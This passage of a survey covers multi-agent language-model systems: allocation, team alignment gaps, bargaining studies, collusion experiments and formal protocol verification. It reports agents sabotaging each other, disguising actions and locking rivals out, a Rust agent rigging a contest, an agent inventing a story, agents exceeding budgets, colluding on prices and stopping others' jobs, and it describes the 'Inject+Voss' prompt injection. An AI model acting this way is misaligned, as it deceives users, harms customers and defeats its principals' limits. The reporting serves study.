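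Partial information lowered GPT-5.1's score by about 15 points and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 34. Discussion helped all four models when they had the full information, because it let them notice and correct mistakes. For GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini, this benefit was large enough that agents with partial information did at least as well as a single agent with full information.

The researchers also offered the agents a solver, a program that calculates the best allocation from an agent's estimate of the resources. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 53 to 81. GPT-5.1's fell from 80 to 76, although the solver's last proposals would have scored 97. GPT-5.1 worked out its own allocation each time and never adopted one of these proposals exactly. An allocation algorithm with a proven guarantee is of little use if agents override it. However, the researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning,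 so the models may be better at arithmetic in normal use.

### Three agents with contradictory instructions

Anthropic also tested agents whose instructions contradicted each other. Three copies of a model shared a machine, and each was told to convert the same program into a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and each model was tested in 120 runs.

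Agents based on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They interfered with each other's work, cut off each other's access and disguised what they were doing. A run could end with one agent locking the others out, all but one giving up, or all three agreeing on a solution.

| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most ended by force or never settled |
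| Opus 4.8 | Most settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Most settled within two hours, some by force at first and later by truce |
| Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had first won by force |

In many of the truces, the agents removed their harmful programs, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide, but nobody would answer during a contact gap.

A truce can also go against what the agents' users want. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language produced the fastest program. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions.

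### When safety is nobody's task

Agents with a common goal can neglect part of it when they divide the work. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on ten consultancy tasks and two software tasks, each of which set a business goal against an ethical one. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics. On the consultancy tasks, teams scored 2.92 points lower than single agents on a 1-to-7 scale of how well proposals followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Single agents refused more requests, which earned them high ethics scores, but excluding refusals still left a gap of 2.27 points.

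Dividing the work was one cause. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended not to consider ethical limits that their own instructions didn't mention. When other agents raised concerns, their colleagues ignored the concerns and then stopped emailing those agents. Reviewers on the software teams often ran the existing tests and approved a colleague's work without checking whether it conflicted with their own work.

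The gap varies by model. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks with the newer Opus 4.5, but stayed at 0.14 in a task about recommending news articles. Two OpenAI models showed no general gap.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause and a remedy. In their main test, a manager divides a job among eight programmers, all agents based on the same model. The job is to build a program that decides which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. No program can meet both targets, because 28 of the patients have sepsis. Even a perfect program would cost $1,445 per patient to reach 95%, and the budget covers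 treatment for only 14 patients.

Teams of Mythos Preview agents caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 35 or 36 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but about 1 with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 with Opus 4.1. In the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from how capable its model is, or from a good result on another task.

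The researchers trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, social psychology's term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it harmed patients, or to try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher after statistical adjustment for these three behaviours. In effect, checking the whole program was an orphaned task, because each programmer was responsible for only one part. The explanation is weaker for the news task, where the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

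Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the team. These are the average gains in the share of sepsis cases caught:

| Change | Gain over the ordinary team |
|---|---|
| A group chat | 12.5 points, not statistically significant |
| A safety document, written by the manager before dividing the work | 15.2 points |
| A safety lead, a programmer responsible for the whole program and free to change any file | 26.4 points |
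| A safety document and a safety lead | 31.8 points |

Peer review among agents did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The safety lead helped largely by restoring the missing tests and repairs. The document had little effect on testing and repair, but it seems to have made the programmers' decisions more cautious. Using both the safety lead and the document was also the most reliable choice in the news task, although teams based on Opus 4.6 still scored 8 points below a single agent. All five models in the study come from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models may respond differently.

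### When one agent does better than a team

A single agent can't miss a teammate's message or pass responsibility to another agent. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested when a team is still worth using by comparing single agents with four kinds of team. They tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and task type, giving each the same tools and amount of computation.

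The largest improvement by a team over a single agent was 80.8%, in financial analysis, where agents could study separate questions and a coordinator combined their answers. The largest decline was 70%, in planning tasks where each step depends on the last, and all four kinds of team did worse than a single agent on those tasks.

Teams generally stopped helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. A capable agent leaves less room for improvement, while coordination still uses computation that could have gone into the work. The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), reports that this threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of further tests on two sets of computing tasks. It describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a system, not a universal law.

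*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the idea in customer service. With the same simulated customers throughout, a single agent was a better choice than a team at every level of capability, and much cheaper. But the team's planner never received the descriptions of the software tools that another agent had to use, and that agent carried out as issued only 25% of the planner's orders to change data. A better-designed team might have done better.

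Comparing systems with equal computation also leaves out time. Ten agents may use more computation than one but finish much sooner when the work can be divided, which is a good reason to use a team for a large search or a million lines of code.

A single agent also needs all the information in one place. Mediratta and colleagues point out that a large organisation can't easily collect thousands of developers' requests before any work starts. Robots out of radio range can't send their information to one planner. Competing firms may refuse to share theirs, in which case their agents have to bargain.

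## When language-model agents bargain for different people

Most experiments on bargaining between language-model agents concern prices, but firms dividing tasks face much the same problem. If robot 1 holds tasks x and y, its firm would save 8 by giving up x. Another firm's robot 2 could do x for 5, so both firms gain at any price between 5 and 8. The price determines how they divide the surplus of 3. A buyer who would pay $8 for a mug and a seller who would accept $5 are in the same position. Each side knows only its own figure and has a reason to hide it.

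The bargaining can fail in three different ways:

- At a price of 7.9, robot 1's firm gains almost nothing. Its agent has made a poor deal, though the firm is still slightly better off than with no deal.
- At a price of 9, the firm loses 1. If it told its agent never to pay more than 8, the agent has gone outside its instructions.
- Suppose a third firm's robot could also do x for 5. Competition should then push the price down towards 5. If the agents for the two robots agree never to ask for less than 7.9, both can profit, but robot 1's firm pays for an agreement it had no part in.

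Evidence about price bargaining is less useful for understanding what happens after agents agree. A sale is nearly complete once both sides accept a price, but agents that have agreed to divide up tasks may still do one twice or not at all.

### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each agent then had $100 to spend and bargained in ordinary language on Slack. Once trading began, no employee approved a deal or advised an agent.

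Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees exchanged real goods based on the deals in one all-Opus market. Agents in that market made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, with more than 500 items on offer.

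Many items sold in more than one version of the market, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. An Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did.

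The employees with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, employees rated Opus's deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. The difference is hard to notice because someone who pays $14 for a lamp has no easy way to find out that another agent would have paid $12.

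One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had no instruction against this, and the price may well have been fair, but he would probably have stopped the purchase if the agent had asked him. Another agent, while arranging for someone to spend a day with an employee's dog, invented a story about moving house. Anthropic notes that the experiment doesn't reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents.

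### How much of the surplus agents find

In a market for real belongings, nobody knows exactly what each item is worth to everyone, so it is hard to tell how much value the agents missed. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, set the values themselves. In their experiment, a seller can make a product for 30 per unit, and a buyer can resell it for 60. The buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40. The seller knows only that both are equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds:

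buyer's profit = 60 × expected sales − payment

seller's profit = payment − 30 × quantity

If demand is high, the best order is 80 units, which cost the seller 2,400 to make. Demand sometimes falls below 80, so the buyer can expect to sell about 76 units for 4,560, assuming a normal distribution with the study's spread of 10 units. Any payment between 2,400 and 4,560 leaves both with a profit, and the surplus is about 2,160. If demand is low, the best order is 40 units, which cost the seller 1,200 to make and should bring the buyer about 2,160.

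A buyer that expects high demand has a reason to hide it. If the seller knew and drove the hardest possible bargain, it would charge 4,560 and leave the buyer no profit. By pretending to expect low demand, the buyer might get 40 units for 2,160, sell them all for 2,400 and keep 240. The pretence also shrinks the total surplus, because the buyer orders too little.

Liang and Xu compared the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a theoretical solution in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs and updates those beliefs when it receives an offer. Bargainers who follow it agree after 1.25 rounds on average. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, out of 9,840 in total, each model faced a copy of itself. The agents in this set agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, but took 2.98 rounds.

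| Models | Agreements | Share of possible surplus | Rounds | Deals in which a side lost money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 100% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

The study reduces the value of a deal with every round, so the extra rounds count as a loss. By that measure, the agents lost about a third of the possible surplus, compared with 4% for the theoretical solution. But two programs can exchange offers in seconds, so the real loss may be tiny. It would be larger if a person had to approve each offer, or if each message had to wait for a satellite to pass overhead.

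### Who gets the larger share

The most capable models found nearly all the surplus but divided it very differently. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. When the three flagship models faced one another, Google's Gemini-3-Pro did best, with 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller, even though it had captured nearly all the surplus when bargaining with itself.

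More capable models got better terms in Project Deal, and Liang and Xu found the same pattern within one company's models. A GPT-5.2 buyer got 52% of the surplus from a GPT-5-mini seller, but a GPT-5-mini buyer got only 35% from a GPT-5.2 seller. Qwen3-Max's results show that the pattern doesn't reliably hold between companies, so a firm can't count on getting better terms just by buying the most capable model. All the agents had similar instructions, so a firm could perhaps correct a model's tendency to give too much away with different instructions.

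The strongest influence on the split was how patient each agent was supposed to be. The researchers told both agents how quickly each side's gains would shrink. These rates accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's main factors explained, although those factors together explained only about 15% of the total variation. A firm can therefore gain by telling its agent to act more patiently than the firm really is. But the agents moved less far from an even split than the theory predicts. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, the theory predicted that the buyer would get 13% of the surplus, but it got 40%.

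People may not bargain much better than language models. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people with language models and with agents built to apply Bayesian statistics in the same multi-player games. People and language models achieved similar total surpluses, though language models traded more cautiously. The Bayesian agents gained the most by making aggressive proposals, even though other players often rejected them.

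### Warm agents and tricked agents

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a competition that tested how much agents' instructions matter. Participants from over 40 countries designed agents, which bargained with one another in more than 180,000 negotiations, ranging from simple sales to contracts with several issues. MIT Sloan doesn't name the models or give an overall agreement rate.

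Agents designed to be warm consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones. "The Art of the Deal" was told to win by ruthless tactics without regard for fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it gained little. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible. It did well at both reaching deals and getting good terms. The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared for each of its nearly 400 negotiations by analysing its goals, ranking the issues and deciding when to walk away.

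These results don't prove that warmth caused the success, since competitors who asked for a warm agent may also have written otherwise better instructions. Instructions mattered much less in Project Deal, where telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices. Employees there described a preferred style in a short interview, while the competitors designed whole strategies.

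Another successful agent, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, hiding an instruction to another agent inside an ordinary message. It sent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from an opening offer to a best and final one, and promised that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. If robot 1's agent followed such an instruction and revealed that it would pay up to 8 for help with task x, robot 2's agent could ask for 7.99. A spending limit of 8 wouldn't prevent this, because the deal, though poor, would be within the limit.

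### Deals outside the instructions

Agents also accept deals that their instructions forbid. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real electronics, vehicles and homes. They collected 100 products and tested 50 of them at five budgets. The buyer knew the retail price and its own budget, and the seller also knew an estimated wholesale cost. The researchers told buyers to stay within budget and sellers never to sell below cost.

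The lowest budget was 80% of the wholesale cost, so every possible deal would break one side's instructions. The right result was no deal, which means that a high agreement rate was not a sign of good bargaining. GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B closed more deals than average at every budget but earned thin profits. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit per sale but completed few sales. The study therefore has no single efficiency figure like Liang and Xu's, but it does show how often each model broke its limits:

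| Model | Buyer went over budget | Seller sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The buyer's agent negotiated a discount and bought the phone for $900. Jiaxin Pei, one of the study's researchers, advised consumers to use such agents to search for information rather than to make decisions.

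When buyers could spend 20% more than the retail price, several models sometimes paid more than retail. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget early on and the buyer revealed it, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary. Even when buyers didn't overpay, they bargained less hard with more money available. The average discount varied by nearly 9 percentage points across budgets. Some weaker models, especially Qwen2.5-7B, kept asking for a lower price until the 30-round limit, even after the seller had named its final price.

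Zhu and colleagues also measured the cost of having a weaker agent. Compared with when both sides used DeepSeek-R1, buyers using one of three weaker models paid 1–2% more, and sellers using those models sold for 7–14% less.

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones follow such limits better. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, the flagship models never accepted a loss-making contract. Nearly all the failures came from the two oldest models, GPT-4o-mini (36%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20%), which were the only two without a reasoning mode. Buyers made most of these mistakes because they had to estimate uncertain sales, while sellers only had to compare the payment with a known cost. A simple program can check the profit before a contract takes effect, and Liang and Xu consider this necessary for weaker models. But a price check would not have stopped the purchase of the second snowboard.

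### Agreements at other people's expense

Agents can follow every instruction and still make a deal that benefits them both but harms somebody else. The clearest examples come from a Bertrand game, in which several sellers offer the same product and customers buy from whoever is cheapest. Suppose four sellers each pay 10 per unit and 100 customers will each pay up to 20 for one unit. If all four charge 20, each sells 25 units and earns 250. A seller that drops its price to 19 gets all the customers and earns 900. If the others cut their prices too, the price soon falls towards 10 and the profits disappear.

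When the game repeats, the sellers may do better by not starting a price war. A seller that undercuts the others earns 900 once, while one that keeps its price at 20 earns 250 every round, or 1,000 after four rounds. Customers would pay about half as much if the sellers competed.

In its August 2026 study of multiagent systems, Anthropic put between three and eight agents in such a game and told each to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One agent warned the others in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but equal prices alone don't prove it, since sellers in a price war also end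 up charging the same. The harm to customers depends on how far the price stays above cost.

Agents based on the same model reason alike. This probably makes it easier for them to keep to a common price without talking, but it can also destroy cooperation. In another of Anthropic's games, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each agent could gain in the short term by betraying the others, but all did worse if everyone did. Although the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

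*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a similar test in a double auction, where buyers submit bids and sellers submit asking prices. Each game had three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. A matched buyer and seller traded at the midpoint of their prices. The agents had a chat channel, but their instructions didn't suggest what to use it for. Sellers used it to agree on minimum prices and to take turns making the best trades.

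A separate model, o3, read the records and scored each game from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. Across 13 models from several companies, the share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. DeepSeek R1 reached 71%, o4-mini 62%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 39% and Claude Opus 4 36%.

Blocking chat between sellers, and between buyers, didn't end the collusion, because individual buyers and sellers then worked together. In one game, a seller using Claude Opus 4 arranged with a buyer to ask for 40 while the buyer bid 64. The midpoint was 52, a price both accepted. If the market matches the lowest asks with the highest bids, this trick also puts them ahead of an honest seller asking 50 and an honest buyer bidding 55, even though those two could have traded at a similar price.

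The percentages are only a rough guide to how often agents would collude in a real market. One of the tested models did the scoring. Each agent was also told that it was purely an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks, which may have made the agents less careful about the law. The experiment didn't test whether an explicit ban on fixing prices would have stopped them.

The same danger applies to auctions for tasks. Even payment rules designed to encourage truthful bids don't stop bidders from agreeing to lie, and these experiments suggest that language-model agents can make such agreements without instruction from their firms. An operator that checks only its own agent's deals may find nothing wrong, because the agent has earned more and stayed within its limits.

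### One agent each, or one for everyone

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied shared resources instead of prices. They compared a coordinator, which is a single agent serving all the users, to a team with a separate agent for each user. They used 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models in each setting: Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max. The users' requests conflicted but left room for a compromise.

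These are the scores for three of the settings, in which team members could exchange messages:

| Shared resource and measure of success | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget: value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for a software release: value of accepted changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
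| Clinic calendar: urgent patients booked in time, with any displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. One user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and coordinators fulfilled it about twice as often as teams did.

With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16. Agents based on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more valuable work in total. A team with one shared goal might welcome that, but here the jobs belonged to separate principals who had not agreed to lose them.

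A team leader with no jobs of its own reduced the problem. When the leader was told to rank jobs by value, teams for 4 and 8 users outperformed the coordinator, but the largest teams did not. In the software queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader if they all knew the release manager's priorities.

The clinic was fully booked, so an agent could fit in an urgent patient only by moving a routine appointment. Many agents avoided this. Opus 5 agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day, and Sonnet 5 agents often suggested a waiting list or the emergency department. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one Opus 5 agent had all of them by the end in 80% of the missed cases, so more messages would not have helped much. Opus 5 teams did better when they could read shared patient notes but not message each other directly, booking patients successfully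 81% of the time instead of 70%.

Clear instructions helped far more. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5. The agents did better than the coordinators had, but the coordinators in that comparison had not received the new instructions.

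The personal assistants often failed because of unread messages. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the user's request, but in about half the runs, depending on the model, the message wasn't in its working context before it paid. When the researchers blocked payment until the agent had read all its messages, Opus 5 teams kept to the request in 73% of runs that had previously failed, compared with 46% when those runs were repeated without the block. Agents also often made unsupported claims about people. A model that checked the transcripts found such claims in more than half of the runs with Claude teams, though the researchers didn't compare its judgements with those of people.

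Using one agent for everyone avoids many of these problems, but it requires all the users to trust that agent with their requests, which competing firms may not do. A shared agent can also be the wrong solution when it affects people who are not its users. For example, a single agent that set prices for all four sellers in the Bertrand game could charge every customer 20 without negotiating a price floor.

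## What can be proved about a negotiation protocol

An experiment shows how agents behave only in the cases tested. For example, an allocation that passed the ten-round stability test used by Lott and Honary could still have changed in the eleventh round. A proof covers every run the protocol allows, including those that depend on a rare delay, but designers first have to state exactly what they want to prove.

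### Safety and liveness

For a single task, the basic requirements are:

- no two agents ever hold the task at the same time;
- some agent eventually holds it;
- the exchange of messages ends.

The first is a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens. The other two are liveness properties, statements that something good eventually happens. A safety property fails at a definite moment, so a recording up to then is enough to prove the failure. A recording can't prove that a task will never have a holder, because an agent might take it a second after the recording ends. To disprove a liveness property, a designer has to show that the agents can get stuck or repeat a cycle forever, as they can when bidding in the bundle algorithm.

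A protocol needs to guarantee both that no task has two holders (safety) and that every task eventually has a holder (liveness), since agents could meet the first requirement alone by refusing every task and the second alone by each taking every task. Liveness depends on the channel, since a manager can't be sure of handing over a task if messages may take forever to arrive.

### Checking every run of a small protocol

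A model checker starts from a protocol's first state, finds every state that can come next, and repeats this for each new state until there are no more to find. A protocol with one manager and two bidders is small enough to check by hand. In one possible state, the manager has a bid from each bidder and prefers bidder 1.

1. The manager offers the task to bidder 1.
2. A bidder that receives an offer takes the task and sends an acceptance.
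3. If the manager has waited too long for bidder 1, it offers the task to bidder 2 instead.
4. The manager records the bidder it is waiting for as the holder when that bidder's acceptance arrives. It ignores any other acceptance.

Every message arrives eventually, but the delay can be any length. The model therefore needs no clock, because the timeout can come at any point while the manager is waiting for bidder 1. Counting from the first offer, the protocol can reach 12 states. In four of them, both bidders hold the task. This run reaches one of those states in three steps:

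| Step | What happens | Manager's record | Who holds the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The manager sends an offer to bidder 1 | Waiting for bidder 1 | Nobody |
| 1 | The offer arrives, and bidder 1 takes the task and sends an acceptance | Waiting for bidder 1 | Bidder 1 |
| 2 | The acceptance is slow, so the manager times out and sends an offer to bidder 2 | Waiting for bidder 2 | Bidder 1 |
| 3 | The offer arrives, and bidder 2 takes the task and sends an acceptance | Waiting for bidder 2 | Both |
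| 4 | Bidder 2's acceptance arrives | Bidder 2 | Both |
| 5 | Bidder 1's acceptance arrives late, and the manager ignores it | Bidder 2 | Both |

All three agents followed the rules, and the manager's final record looks normal. A longer timeout would make this run rarer, but it would rule it out only if the designer knew the longest possible delay.

One repair separates accepting the task from taking it. A bidder that receives an offer sends an acceptance and waits. The manager confirms the first bidder whose acceptance arrives, even if it arrives after the timeout, and refuses the other. A bidder takes the task only when it receives the confirmation. The repaired protocol can reach 24 states, and no state has two bidders holding the task. Every run ends within seven steps with exactly one bidder holding the task, so all three properties hold.

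If the channel can also lose messages, the safety property still holds, because the manager never confirms more than one bidder, but the protocol no longer guarantees liveness. If the confirmation is lost, the manager has recorded a holder but nobody does the task. The manager could confirm the other bidder after a second timeout, but this would bring back the original fault. The two generals' problem shows that more messages can't remove this dilemma, although a lease can limit how long it lasts.

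Designers can still calculate how likely a failure is. Suppose each message has an independent 25% chance of being lost, and the manager times out only when an offer or acceptance has been lost. The manager then sends a confirmation in 81% of runs, and it arrives in 61%. If the manager sends three copies of the confirmation, at least one arrives in 80% of runs. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) describes probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM and Storm, that do these calculations for larger models. If the model leaves some decisions open, such as when to time out, these tools can find the lowest and highest probability across all possible choices.

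### The Contract Net without deadlines

*Modelling and Analysing the Contract Net Protocol* (Billington, Gupta and Gallasch, 2008) checks an extended Contract Net with two stages of bidding. The auctioneer first grants one bid provisionally. The provisional winner then sends a final bid, while the losers may improve theirs. The auctioneer can then confirm the winner, or switch to a better bid and repeat the second stage.

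They modelled the protocol as a coloured Petri net, a diagram in which tokens carrying data, such as a bidder's name and status, move between places according to fixed rules. A program then listed every state the tokens could reach:

| Bidders | States | Time to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | Under 1 second |
| 2 | 115 | Under 1 second |
| 3 | 934 | 1 second |
| 4 | 7,761 | 18 seconds |
| 5 | 63,542 | 21 minutes |

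An exchange with n bidders can end in n + 1 ways, either with a contract for one of them or with no contract. The auctioneer's record matches the bidders' records in every ending. The second stage can repeat, but the agents can reach an ending from every state, so the exchange finishes unless they keep choosing to repeat that stage. Billington and colleagues conjecture that this holds for any number of bidders, but they checked only up to five. Each extra bidder multiplies the number of states by about eight, so an exchange with ten bidders would have more than two billion states.

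In the model, the channel can reorder messages but never loses them. Every bidder always bids, and the auctioneer waits for all the bids, however long they take. Because the model has no timeout, it could not have revealed the fault in the small example.

The extension lets bidders deal with several auctioneers at once, but the published analysis covers only one auctioneer and leaves prices out of the messages. The analysis therefore can't show what goes wrong when a robot wins two tasks after calculating each bid as if it would do only that task.

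### Bidding policies that prevent agreement

In *An Alloy Verification Model for Consensus-Based Auction Protocols*, Mirzaei and Esposito checked whether all agents in a consensus auction have the same list of winners and winning bids after a number of messages equal to the number of items times the diameter of the network. Alloy converts a model into a large logical formula and looks for a case that breaks the stated property.

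Even a very small model, with three agents and two items, produced a formula of about 259,000 clauses and took about a day to check. A more efficient way of writing the model reduced the formula to about 190,000 clauses and the check to less than two hours.

Agreement depended on a combination of two policies:

| How agents score tasks | After losing a task, they keep their later claims | After losing a task, they release their later claims and bid again |
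|---|---|---|
| With diminishing marginal gain | Agreement | Agreement |
| Without it | Agreement | Bids can cycle forever |

A designer who tested each policy separately might find nothing wrong. But the bad combination can be hard to avoid, because releasing later claims keeps bids accurate and, as *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* notes, many realistic tasks don't have diminishing marginal gain.

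Mirzaei and Esposito suggest that agents sign their messages and keep a history of their neighbours' bids, so that they can recognise and ignore repeat bids by hostile agents on items those agents have lost.

A counterexample with three agents proves that the rules can fail. Finding no such counterexample is only weaker evidence that the rules work, because a fault might appear only with a fourth agent.

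### Proofs for teams of any size

*Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems* (2026) avoids the limit on team size for some algorithms. It reduces verification for any number of processes to a finite system of counters, which an ordinary model checker can search. The four case studies include leader election in Raft, a widely used method of keeping copies of data consistent, and consensus algorithms that tolerate machines that crash or send false messages. Each check took less than 15 seconds. But the models treat random choices as arbitrary ones, so they can't show that the algorithms finish.

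Another method is to use a proof assistant, such as Isabelle or Lean, to check every step of a proof written by a person or an AI system. Such a proof can cover any number of agents, but only the properties that somebody wrote down. *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (2013) used Isabelle to prove that the rules of a VCG auction are sound, and generated a working program from the same definitions. According to *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016), this work guarantees that the auction allocates only the available goods, never sets a negative price and gives one definite result for any set of bids. These guarantees do not show that bidders do best by being honest. *Computer-aided verification in mechanism design* (2015) points out this gap and verifies truthfulness as well.

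*EconCSLib* (2026) used Lean to check that a greedy auction is truthful. This is useful because VCG payments usually stop being truthful when the allocation is approximate. The library fully covers 31 of the 39 statements in its account of the original auction paper. Completing the rest would require results about computational complexity that the library lacks.

Partial proofs like this are easy to overstate. *Bidirectionality is Necessary in Cellular Machines for Exact-Arrival Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2026) concerns agents that must reach their destinations at exact times. Lean checked the smallest case of some lemmas, a Python program checked cases up to six times as long, and other steps rely on pen-and-paper arguments. The researchers ask others not to call one of the theorems "Lean verified" without this qualification.

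Machine-checked proofs used to take experts years, but AI is reducing the work. According to *CompCert4Lean* (2026), coding agents ported a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks. The agents worked on many proofs in parallel but could not change accepted definitions or theorem statements. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to judge whether the statement expresses what they want.

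### Monitoring the system that actually flies

Even a complete proof about a protocol cannot rule out faults outside the model. On the Starling satellites, the errors that blocked manoeuvres were in the navigation software and the timing of thruster commands, and a model of how the satellites divide observations would not have covered either of these.

A runtime monitor partly fills this gap by checking the real system's messages and actions as it runs. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages. Engineers wrote 20 formal requirements, verified the grasping algorithm with the program Dafny, and generated monitors from the same requirements. They ran the monitors in simulation and on the physical test bed.

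Monitors can also have faults. NASA's Langley Research Center flew drones with monitors that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) explains that the team had a proof that the monitors' C code was correct. The team relied on measurements and random tests to support the claims that the monitors would not crash or use too much time and memory.

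A monitor can't detect that something will never happen, so designers have to replace "eventually" with a deadline, such as "within 60 seconds". The monitor also needs records from more than one agent, or it will miss faults such as duplicate tasks. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) addresses such faults in surveillance swarms. When poor communications leave too little evidence, its monitor reports "unknown" instead of implying that there are no faults.

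### Checking language-model agents

A language model's possible messages are too numerous to list, but a model checker can treat each of the language model's decisions as a free choice and explore every option. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method during protocol design. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote coordination protocols for 48 tasks, a model checker searched them for faults, and Claude used the steps leading to each fault to repair the protocol. Thirty protocols passed the first time, and the rest needed between one and four repairs. The largest protocol had 7.7 million states, but every final check took less than a minute.

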